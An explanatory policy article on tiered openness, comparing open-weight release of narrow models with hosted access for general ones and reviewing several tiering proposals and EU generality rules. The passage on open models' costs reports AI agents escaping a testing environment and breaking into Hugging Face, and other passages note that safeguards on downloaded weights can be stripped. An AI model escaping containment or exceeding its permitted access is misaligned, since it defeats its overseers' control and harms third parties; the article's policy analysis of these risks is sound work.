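# Tiered openness for AI models: releasing narrow models openly and keeping general ones behind hosted access

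## Open weights, hosted access and the case for a split

Tiered openness is a proposed compromise in the dispute over whether AI developers should publish their models. Depending on what a model can do, its developer would either be allowed to release it for anyone to download or have to keep it on the developer's own servers, where people could use it but not copy it.

The dispute is commercial as well as technical. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies signed an open letter defending downloadable models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. *The Great AI Rift* (NDTV, 2026), an opinion column, points out that Nvidia makes the chips that downloaded models run on, and that the companies on the other side sell access to their models and would be giving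 away their product if they published them.

### What a developer publishes

A current AI model is a neural network, a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output by passing it through layers of simple arithmetic. The model's weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that set how strongly one part of the network influences another. During training, a computer runs examples through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to bring the output closer to the desired one. The finished weights hold what the model has learned.

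An AI model is expensive to train but cheap to copy. Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of computing on specialised chips. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost at around $6 million. Training produces a file, and the model becomes open-weight when its developer puts that file online for anyone to download.

"Open weights" means only that the weights are released. Many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary*, so outsiders can run and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch. Traditional open source would include those parts. The weights matter most for control, though, because anyone who has them can run the model and alter it by fine-tuning (training it further on new data).

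Downloading a model's weights is easier than running the model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that the largest Llama 3.1 model needs at least eight high-end chips at roughly $25,000 each, while a model with eight billion parameters (the weights, plus a few related numbers) can run on a personal computer. Someone without the chips can rent them or pay a company that hosts the model.

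### What the developer gives up

The alternative is hosted access, where the developer keeps the model's weights and people use the model through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

With hosted access, every request passes through machines that the developer controls. The developer can monitor what people do with the model, cap the number of requests, block certain subjects or admit only certain customers. It can also update the model for every user at once, revoke the accounts of people who break the rules, and withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous. Many of these controls are outside the model itself. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes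 the model from the system around it, which may include content filters, usage logs and a user interface. People who download the weights are not obliged to build that system.

In its comment to a US government inquiry on open weights, OpenAI (2024) reported that it had worked with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to assist their operations. Had the weights been public, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware, and OpenAI would never have come across them. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the mechanism is hard to dispute. Hosts may not catch misuse reliably, though, because a request to find flaws in software may come from an attacker or a defender, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that hosts can always tell which.

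None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. Users can share copies even after the developer has taken the original offline, and they can remove the safeguards trained into the model. Repairs reach only those who choose to install them, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese model developer Z.AI. A licence may forbid certain uses, but someone has to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's terms explicitly prohibited. Many people run open models on commercial hosting platforms, which know what they are hosting, so a developer could still arrange some monitoring with them, but this would not cover copies on users' own machines.

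A developer can publish a closed model later, but it cannot take back weights it has already released. Mistakenly withholding a model therefore loses time and benefits but can be reversed, unlike mistakenly publishing one. The argument for caution rests largely on this asymmetry, because there is little evidence of actual catastrophe. Özcan and colleagues, who favour caution, conceded in mid-2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, though they would not take that as evidence of safety.

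### What openness gives in return

The developer's loss of control appeals to many users. A hospital or a bank can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending patient records or client accounts to another company. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas hosts retire models on their own schedule. Kapoor and colleagues complain that this has undermined science, since nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its owner has switched off. Users can also adapt an open model to a small language or a specialised trade that the developer has no commercial reason to serve.

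Some research is impossible without the weights. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, requires reading internal values that an ordinary API does not provide. Other research needs a model without the host's filters. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study that used language models to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, which most hosted models would have suppressed.

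Open weights also allow competition, since any firm with servers can sell access to the model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), a think-tank proposal for more open releases, argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The bank Revolut says it cut coding costs by 90% when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* (2026). This is one company's own figure, and probably a favourable case.

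The same article reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which runs the main public library of open models. Hugging Face used open models to defend itself. An executive at another software firm said this was because Hugging Face could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models.

Publishing weights does not by itself bring all of these benefits. Weights without the training data will not show where a bias came from, and cheap models do little to reduce the concentration of chipmaking in a few firms. Few studies have measured the economic benefit directly, so Özcan and colleagues had to infer it from research on open science and open-source software.

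### Narrow models, general-purpose models and agents

There are different kinds of models, but both lists treat them as one. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generating models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

A narrow model does one task or a few similar ones. A phone app that names a bird from a photograph uses a narrow model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives playing chess and ranking search results as other examples. A general-purpose model handles many unrelated tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The same chatbot can draft a letter of complaint, explain a tax form and suggest a spreadsheet formula. An agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. If told to arrange a weekend away, it would look up trains,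 compare hotels, fill in the booking form and pay.

Agents are typically general-purpose models with extra software around them. This complicates any rule about release, because once a developer publishes the model, anyone can add the software.

Companies already release some models openly and keep others behind hosted access. OpenAI has published the weights of Whisper, a speech-to-text model, and released more open-weight models in 2025, but according to NDTV's column it keeps its best systems behind an API.

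### From staged release to a gradient

The idea of a middle course developed with OpenAI's early language models. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and the company worried that people would use it for things like phishing emails. So in 2019 it tried a staged release, publishing four versions of increasing size over nine months and looking for misuse in between. It saw no significant misuse and published the full weights.

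A year later, OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and offered access through an API. The reasons it gave at the time included raising money for research and being able to respond to harmful uses it had not foreseen. Both commercial interest and caution favored an API, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each influenced the decision.

Shevlane developed a theory of this practice. He uses the term "structured access" for hosted access with rules on who may use the model, for what, and under what monitoring. It requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern what the user does with the model. For example, a developer that does not want its model to diagnose illness might vet applicants and reject those who plan to use it that way. Modification controls stop the user from altering or reproducing the model to escape the use controls. Hosting already provides much of the modification control,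 because the user has no copy to alter.

Shevlane also explained why publishing most of a model and holding back a piece tends to fail. Microsoft researchers, worried about offensive output, released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot could not reply without that code, but users who found a substitute online had a working version. He argues more generally that a user who knows enough to put software to good use also knows enough to misuse it, so a developer who controls only information cannot allow good uses while preventing bad ones.

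Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, describes six levels of release: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through a simple interface, access through an API, downloadable weights, and full openness with data and code. Among releases from 2018 to 2022, she found that language models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, while more powerful ones, especially from large companies, tended to be closed. This was a kind of tiered system, though nobody had designed it. Her history also shows that the weights of a hosted model can leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through hosted access, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after twelve days.

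Staged release is still in use. Z.AI let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 first, then widened access through an API, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. Staging determines only when a model is published, whereas under tiered openness some models might never be published.

### Marginal risk

Deciding which models to release openly and which to keep behind hosted access requires knowing their marginal risk. This is the risk that releasing a model adds, compared with what people can already obtain from a web search, older software or existing models. A language model does not add risk by reciting facts about a disease from Wikipedia, for example, because people can already look them up.

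Kapoor and colleagues turned the concept into a procedure of six steps for any particular kind of misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist already.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
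6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but they did not on their own show an added risk. The researchers also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had long had such tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because fine-tuned open models let non-experts make images of a specific person, and many of those models run on a phone or a laptop, where no host can intervene. Image generators are far from the most general AI models, so the clearest added harm in this analysis did not come from the broadest systems.

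In the same year the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which had run the inquiry OpenAI responded to, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts that the agency also recommended building the capacity to monitor capabilities and to act as they grew. Both judgements describe the models of early 2024. The one on software flaws predates the break-in at Hugging Face by two years, and it would be rash to apply it to current models without repeating the analysis.

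The procedure's designers acknowledge that it covers only threats somebody has thought of and offers no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits of release. In addition, if the baseline includes models that are already public, every release raises the baseline for the next one, and a series of small increases in risk can each pass the test while the total added risk grows. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, as well as each new model.

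### The compromise and its three questions

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, from models that might pose major risks however a developer deploys them. Tiered openness is meant for the first group. In its simplest form, the developer publishes narrow models, such as a bird identifier, and keeps the general-purpose assistant, along with any model that could drive a capable agent, behind structured access. The published models form the open tier, and the rest form the closed tier.

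The split keeps controls on general models, where losing them would do the most harm, and gives them up for narrow models such as bird identifiers, which rarely need to be recalled. Its drawbacks fall mostly on researchers and smaller firms, because an open tier of narrow models offers little to someone who wants to study the inside of a leading assistant or compete with it. The AI Policy and Governance Working Group's *Recommendations to the US Department of Commerce on Open Foundation AI Models* (2024) therefore combined a policy bias towards openness with small delays and tests in proportion to the risk of a release.

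Any such rule has to specify which models can be released openly, who tests them, and how to account for people combining them. The decision to release a model could depend on its breadth of ability or its capacity for harm, but the image generators show that these criteria can lead to different decisions about the same model. The developer knows the model best but also has the largest stake in the test result, and a fair test has to cover what others could turn the model into as well as the version released. A regulator who examines releases one at a time could approve a dozen narrow models without testing what they can do together.

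## The main proposals and how they sort models

Most detailed proposals for tiered openness sort models by how capable or dangerous they are, and hardly any rely purely on the split between narrow and general models. Several would allow a general-purpose model in the open tier once it had passed a test.

Two early proposals gave more weight to a model's breadth. The Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, issued deployment guidance in 2023 that matches types of model to types of release. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, wrote model legislation in 2024 with a fast track for narrow tools. The fast track makes approval easier, but it does not by itself let anyone download the tools.

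Elizabeth Seger and colleagues, also writing in 2023, looked only at highly capable models. Chai Toh and Vasu Jain report in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that Seger's group advised against unrestricted release of the most capable systems. The group instead suggested staged release and gated access to keep many of the benefits of open source.

### Counting risky properties

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is at once highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent. He thinks people can manage systems that lack one of these properties, and that the worst risks come from the combination. He defines a strong degree of each:

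- An autonomous system can carry out long tasks or take complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or someone could easily get it to do so.
- A general system has a wide scope, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and can learn new ones.
- An intelligent system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to manage this across a broad range of tasks.

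His tiers depend on how many of the three properties are strong in a system. If none are, the system faces no requirements. If one is strong, the developer can train the system freely but may need a safety case before deploying it, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. If two are strong, the developer must register the training with a national authority, then get an approved safety case and independent audits before deployment. If all three are strong, the authority must also approve the developer's safety and security plan before training starts. In the final tier, any model above a cap on computing is banned until an international agreement lifts the cap.

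Aguirre would support this by making developers of systems with all three properties liable for any harm those systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless. Developers who could show that their system was weak, narrow or passive would face only the ordinary liability rules.

In Aguirre's examples, GPT-4 is strong in generality but not in autonomy or intelligence, while AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong in intelligence but not in generality. Breadth and expertise count equally, so a broad chatbot and a narrow scientific tool are in the same tier. Counting strong properties also leaves out what a system is expert in. An expert virology system could be narrow and passive, and so have only one strong property, but Aguirre concedes in a note that it should probably go in a higher tier.

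Aguirre's tiers cover training and deployment, with no separate category for open weights. He rules out any exemption for them, and he wants assessors to assume that people will remove whatever safeguards they can from widely available models. In practice, developers could not release most models in his upper tiers for download. For a system with two strong properties, national authorities must approve the safety case wherever people can use the model. People can use a downloaded model anywhere, so, read literally, the rule would require every country's approval. A system with all three properties needs a kill switch that nobody can remove, which no developer can guarantee for weights on somebody else's computer. In *Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, Aguirre explicitly asks for strong restrictions on public release, like those on the details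 of nuclear and explosive technology.

A model may be hard to keep in the tier for systems with two strong properties. Aguirre admits that pushing one property very hard tends to raise the others, and that a very general and capable system may be easy to make autonomous. His definition of autonomy includes what others could easily get a system to do, so the leading assistants of 2026 probably have all three properties already.

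### Evidence before release

Özcan and colleagues deal only with advanced general-purpose models, so they can't sort models into tiers by breadth. Under their proposal, the safer a model is shown to be, the more openly it could be released. Government AI safety institutes would develop risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would test each model against those standards before releasing it.

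They expect most models could stay open. For frontier models that exceed a safety threshold but still offer a clear scientific benefit, they suggest letting only credentialed researchers download the weights. They take the idea from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank, which vets the researchers who apply for its data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that gives no access to the weights. They would withhold any model that nobody can release safely, and they accept that as capabilities grow, some models may be unsafe to release under any tier. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, a short restatement from their think tank, the Centre for Future Generations, also envisages stricter conditions for more advanced systems and, in future, limiting some weights to verified users.

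Letting verified researchers download a model is a compromise between hosted access and publication. The researchers can look inside the model, but a leak from any one of them would make it public.

Özcan and colleagues want common standards because companies currently make inconsistent decisions. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated the same month, scored higher than Opus 4 on a combined index of general benchmarks. One company can therefore publish a model with roughly the same general ability as one that another company treats as hazardous, and there is no shared test to settle who is right. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the comparison doesn't show that R1 was equally dangerous.

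*A Safe Path to Open Weights* has since described a similar approach, explaining how the developer Thinking Machines decided to publish two general-purpose models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company's rule is to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It might start with API access for a few users, then open a monitored service to everyone, then perhaps release the weights. An intermediate stage can be hosted fine-tuning, where customers adapt the model on the provider's servers and the provider can still revoke access. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial reason to favor that stage.

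Before publishing Inkling, the company ran its own safety tests and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do without safeguards. These versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models offer, so the company concluded that publication was unlikely to add material risk. This is a test of marginal risk, so it also has the problem of the rising baseline.

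Thinking Machines judges both whether a model is safe and whether society is ready for it. A model that the company held back last year could therefore become publishable, unchanged, if defenders have since patched their systems. Aguirre's tiers do not account for such changes because they depend on the AI system's properties. Thinking Machines admits that it has not yet settled what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure readiness.

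### A duty to publish

In a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer propose a trade to get American companies to publish more models.

The leading American labs have asked Congress for an antitrust safe harbor, a legal protection that would let competitors cooperate on security threats without breaking competition law. One of those threats is distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Gupta, Fuller and Speer propose granting the protection on the condition that any lab claiming it releases capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The Manhattan Institute newsletter announcing the plan, *New Policy Memo*, presents these releases as an obligation, but only labs that claimed the protection would have to make them.

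Gupta, Fuller and Speer are motivated by competition with China. Between February 2025 and February 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, against 36.5% for American ones. American releases are voluntary and irregular, so businesses can't plan around the next one. Gupta, Fuller and Speer argue that a release schedule would fix this.

The models have to be good enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the labs' intellectual property. The proposal describes the range of models that meet these conditions as narrow, and a figure it cites suggests how narrow. The UK AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by only four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. To beat them at those tasks, an American model would have to trail the frontier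 by less than that. The open tier in this proposal would consist of general-purpose models close to the best in the world half a year earlier.

A predictable release schedule is also hard to combine with a serious test. If evaluators sometimes fail a model, its release is delayed, and businesses that planned around the schedule can't rely on it. But people will reasonably wonder whether the evaluators could fail a model if no release is ever delayed.

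### Toh and Jain's three tiers

Toh and Jain offer the most explicit sorting rule. They propose that public bodies, rather than developers, decide who may obtain a system and on what terms.

Tier 1, which Toh and Jain call AI for Learning, covers small systems for students, teachers and the curious public. Developers would limit these systems' abilities by design and could publish the weights for anonymous download. Tier 2, AI for Exploration, serves researchers and businesses. Weaker systems in this tier might still have open weights, perhaps with a licence that restricts their use, while stronger ones might require registration, identity checks and monitoring. Tier 3 is for systems at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, through structured access, and developers would not release the weights publicly. Toh and Jain also want a ceiling on capability, above which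 nobody should build or deploy a system.

Four axes determine the tier:

- Capability (C) comes from the computing used in training, benchmark scores, and tests of whether the system gives real help with things like biological or cyber attacks. Computing should only set a minimum, because training methods become more efficient. The tests of dangerous abilities should carry the most weight at the border between Tiers 2 and 3.
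- Autonomy (A) runs from level 0 to level 4. At level 0 the system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools within a single turn, with a person confirming. At level 2 it carries out plans of several steps with human checkpoints. At level 3 it works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start other agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 push a system towards Tier 3.
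- Domain consequence (D) is high in fields such as biological design, defence, aviation, critical infrastructure and financial markets.
- Usage and safety (S) combines the developer's declared purpose with the evidence that the system is safe.

This list does not include breadth. A small general chatbot could sit in Tier 1, while a specialised system in a high-consequence field belongs in a higher tier than a general-purpose system of equal capability. The rule can therefore restrict access to a narrow model while allowing a general one to be released openly.

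Each axis gives a tier number from 1 to 3, and the system goes into the highest:

T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

The scores are not averaged, so a system with three 1s and one 3 is in Tier 3. The declared purpose sets a minimum tier. A system offered for general education is a candidate for Tier 1. One offered for research or development is at least Tier 2, and one offered for autonomous operation, or for operational use in a high-consequence field, is at least Tier 3. Purpose can raise a system's tier but can't lower it below what its capability score requires. A frontier model sold as a homework helper would still be in Tier 3 because of its capability score.

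Toh and Jain don't work through any examples. With illustrative scores, their rule might sort some familiar kinds of model like this:

| System | T_C | T_A | T_D | T_S | T | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tutoring model for schools | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Open to anyone |
| Speech transcriber, offered to software developers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Probably open, perhaps under a restrictive licence |
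| Protein-design model, offered to laboratories | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | No public download |
| Coding agent that works alone for hours | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | No public download |
| The coding agent's model, without the agent software | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Open or gated |

The safety half of the fourth axis complicates even the tutoring model, which otherwise looks easy to classify. If someone has shown that a system's safeguards can be removed, Toh and Jain would give it the narrowest access in its tier or provisionally move it up a tier. They also argue that safeguards on open weights are generally easy to remove, so the provision, read strictly, would apply to nearly every open model. An assessor would have to decide that a small tutor has nothing dangerous behind its safeguards and exempt it.

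The transcriber reaches Tier 2 only because of its declared purpose. An everyday utility doesn't clearly fit any of the purpose categories (learning, exploration and frontier work), and a developer who offered the same model to the public as a study aid could score it 1. The domain axis also covers where people deploy a system. If an airport used the transcriber in its control tower, the score would rise to 3 because the domain would be aviation, but a developer who had published the weights might never find out.

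The protein-design model's outcome depends only on its field. Toh and Jain don't specify how much higher a specialised system should score, so another assessor might give a weak one a 2. The evidence for a 3 is also open to dispute. Özcan and colleagues describe a 2025 report in which the US National Academies judged that biological design tools could not, at the time, produce pandemic-level pathogens autonomously.

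The two coding rows matter most in practice. The agent is in Tier 3 because it acts alone for long periods, but its underlying model answers only when prompted, so it falls in Tier 2, where the developer might be able to publish it. Anyone could then add the agent software. Toh and Jain themselves argue that a safety evaluation of a published model does not carry over to the systems others build from it. To be consistent, an assessor would have to score a model for open release by the autonomy others could give it, as under Aguirre's definition. That would put the model in Tier 3 with the agent.

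Taking the maximum also biases errors upwards. If a harmless model belongs in Tier 1 and has an independent 10% chance of being scored too high on each of the four axes, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A fifth axis would increase that chance. Erring upwards may be sensible for an agent near the frontier, but it could harm the small open models that Tier 1 is meant to protect.

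### The bound on access

Toh and Jain also give a continuous version of the scheme. X stands for how broad the access to a system is, from 0 (nobody may use it) to 1 (anyone may download it anonymously). It must stay at or below a bound that depends on the same four quantities:

X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

The bound must fall or stay the same as a model's capability, its autonomy or the stakes in its domain increase, and must rise or stay the same as its demonstrated safety increases. It reaches zero when capability hits its ceiling.

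To find the bound for a system, a regulator first decides how much expected harm to tolerate. Expected harm depends on the system's capability, autonomy and domain, and on the controls that come with access, such as identity checks, logs and the power to revoke an account. These controls weaken as access widens. The bound is the widest access at which expected harm stays within the regulator's limit. For the small tutor, harm might be tolerable with no controls, so X could be 1. For the coding agent, the regulator would narrow access until the controls were strong enough.

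These conditions rule out little. For example, a bound of 1 for every system below the ceiling and 0 at the ceiling satisfies them, because it never rises with capability. That bound would let anyone download any system below the ceiling, which is the policy Toh and Jain argue against. Only estimates of expected harm would exclude it, and Toh and Jain provide none. They also use the letter S in two ways. In the tier rule, S includes declared purpose, which can move a system up a tier, whereas in the bound a higher S means more demonstrated safety and wider access. A regulator would therefore need two separate scores.

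Someone also has to decide which tier each model belongs in. Developers could do it quickly, but nobody would check their work. Legislators could set thresholds, as the EU has for the largest models, but this is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer independent bodies: national AI safety institutes and an international standards organisation modelled on the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards. The IETF is an odd precedent, because its standards are voluntary and the new body would have to keep some weights from being released.

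Toh and Jain have not tested their framework, and the curves in their graphs are schematic rather than measured. They accept that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless, so they expect the framework to make open frontier releases rarer but not end them. A simple first test would be to have two teams of assessors sort the same twenty models into tiers and see how often they agreed.

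### Which proposals confine general models

Nearly every proposal calls for some kind of evidence, so it is more useful to sort them by whether any test result would allow a developer to release a leading general-purpose model openly. If none would, the proposal in effect keeps that model behind hosted access.

| Proposal | What decides the tier | Who decides | What developers may do | Could evidence open a leading general model? |
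|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Number of strong properties among autonomy, generality and intelligence, plus a cap on computing | National authorities, later with international agencies | Release weak systems freely; meet heavier conditions with each strong property; build nothing above the cap | Hardly, because the kill switch must be impossible to remove |
| Özcan and colleagues | Demonstrated safety | Developers, under standards from AI safety institutes | Publish most models; offer some only to vetted researchers; withhold any that nobody can release safely | Yes |
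| Thinking Machines | Evidence about the model and about society's defences | The developer | Widen access in stages, possibly as far as open weights | Yes |
| Manhattan Institute | Independent risk evaluation | Independent evaluators | Labs that claim antitrust protection must publish capable models on a schedule | Yes, and the lab then has to publish |
| MAIAM | Highest of four scores | Independent public bodies | Publish in Tier 1; publish or gate in Tier 2; give only structured access in Tier 3 | No, because safety evidence cannot lower the capability score |

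Under Aguirre's proposal, a general-purpose assistant that is a few months behind the best closed models, with expert-level skill in many fields and no agent software attached, would have at least two strong properties. The approvals he requires would in practice keep its weights private. Under Toh and Jain's proposal, its treatment would depend on where their independent body set the threshold for frontier models. A few points on a test of dangerous abilities could move it from a possible open release to structured access.

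Özcan and colleagues would wait for the safety test results. Thinking Machines would also consider what people could already download, and would probably publish the assistant if it added nothing dangerous. Gupta, Fuller and Speer think labs should release exactly this sort of model. A lab that had claimed the antitrust protection would have to publish the assistant if it passed its evaluation.

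## Sorting by breadth and autonomy

The simplest version of tiered openness sorts models by breadth. The case for doing so is mostly about testing. A developer can't take weights back after publishing them, so it needs to know beforehand how bad the worst use could be.

Testers can find bad uses of a model, but they can't easily show they have found the worst one. If they try 500 uses, the worst result only sets a minimum for how much harm the model could do. For a narrow model, the worst case is probably not far above that minimum. A bird identifier, for example, accepts only photographs, and testers can check thousands of them. A general-purpose model accepts any instruction a person can put into words, so testers will try only a tiny share of its possible uses.

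Models also develop some abilities that nobody trained them for. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi et al., 2025) mentions models that could create and understand pictures made of typed characters, although nobody had trained them to see. This ability is harmless, but a developer would have had no reason to test for it.

Fine-tuning makes the worst use even harder to predict. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique for predicting how far a given amount of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour, and they doubt that one will appear soon. They also note that European rules for high-risk AI products treat a change as substantial if it alters the product's intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no intended purpose to compare against.

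People can fine-tune narrow models too. But narrow AI needs retraining for each new task, as Aguirre points out, so someone who wants to misuse it has to find the data, skill and computing power to retrain it. A general-purpose model may do the new task when prompted, without retraining.

The argument for releasing narrow models openly has a gap, because narrowness limits what a model can do but not how people use its output. A police state could run a speech transcriber on millions of intercepted phone calls. A narrow model can also be dangerous because of the one task it performs, as a tool for designing viruses might be.

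### How the European Union defines generality

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. Developers of these models must, among other duties, publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't require them to keep the weights private, and it relaxes some duties for open-source releases. But a rule that confined general models to hosted access would need a definition of this kind.

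The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials decided that a precise list of tasks was not feasible and gave an indicative test instead. A model should count as general-purpose if it meets two conditions:

- Its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a common measure of a model's scale.
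- It can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text.

Training compute reflects both a model's size and the amount of data it learned from. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens, and a model with three billion after about 5.6 trillion. The European Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for generality, but developers can estimate it fairly easily.

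The Commission includes language in its condition on outputs because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. The Commission accepts that image and video generators are typically narrower, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures.

The threshold is only loosely connected to breadth. The Commission's draft set it at 10²² FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and the final text. The Commission raised the figure tenfold after deciding that several of its reference models were unrepresentative, because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research. It had not found that models between the two figures were narrow.

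The guidelines also give examples of models that would fall outside the definition even if their training took 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold. Models that only play chess or simulate the weather are excluded because they don't generate the listed outputs. Others meet the indicative test but are excluded because they do only a narrow set of tasks, such as transcribing speech, reading text aloud, sharpening images, filling in missing parts of images or generating songs from lyrics. A sound-effects model is also excluded, even if it can produce some poor-quality speech.

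Conversely, a model below the threshold can still count as general-purpose if it can do a wide enough range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls the test "not an absolute rule". The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

These exceptions produce sensible results, but they require someone to decide whether a model does one task or many, a judgment the numbers were supposed to avoid. The Commission treats transcription as a narrow set of tasks, although a good transcription model might handle dozens of languages and both medical dictation and football commentary. It treats generating images from text as potentially many tasks, although one could just as easily call that a single task with many subjects.

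### Measuring breadth

If breadth is measured by counting how many different tasks a model does well, the result depends on who chose the tasks. If 60 of 100 tasks involve programming, a model that can only program could score 60% and look fairly broad. Averaging scores across benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, is also a problem because benchmarks differ in difficulty and in how much guessing helps. A model that guesses will do better on a quiz with two options per question than on one with four.

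Burden and colleagues propose a more careful method in a study for the Commission's research centre, though the study doesn't represent the Commission's position. From a list of 14 abilities, they chose four that seemed most relevant to generality: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and forming abstractions, and reasoning with numbers and logic. They accept that others could defend a different selection.

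Their method has five steps:

1. A language model rates each test question by how much it demands of each ability, following a written scale.
2. The model under assessment answers the questions.
3. For each ability, assessors group the questions by level of demand. At each level, they leave out questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a hard sum doesn't drag down a model's reading score.
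4. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right.
5. Assessors combine the four scores into an average, or count how many reach a pass mark.

The last step matters a great deal for uneven models. Suppose that two models have the following invented scores, and that the pass mark is 3.5:

| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | 4 | 6 |
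| Understanding and expression | 4 | 2 |
| Learning and abstraction | 4 | 2 |
| Numbers and logic | 4 | 6 |
| Arithmetic mean | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Abilities that pass | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. It is 4.0 for both models, so a rule based on it would classify both as general. The harmonic mean gives more influence to low scores. For the specialist it is

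4 ÷ (1/6 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 3.0

which is below the pass mark. Counting passes would also exclude the specialist if the rule required three abilities out of four, but not if it required only two.

The harmonic mean can still give a narrow model and a broad one the same score. A third model that scored 3 on every ability would be as broad as the generalist, only weaker, but its harmonic mean would be 3.0, the same as the specialist's. A single average can't show both how able a model is and how evenly its abilities are spread. *Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) puts performance and generality on separate axes of a grid.

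Burden and colleagues tried their method on 15 language models, all now at least a year and a half old. The arithmetic and harmonic means never differed by more than 0.14, because the models had fairly even abilities. But the sample included no chess engine or transcriber, so the results don't show whether the method can tell a narrow model from a broad one.

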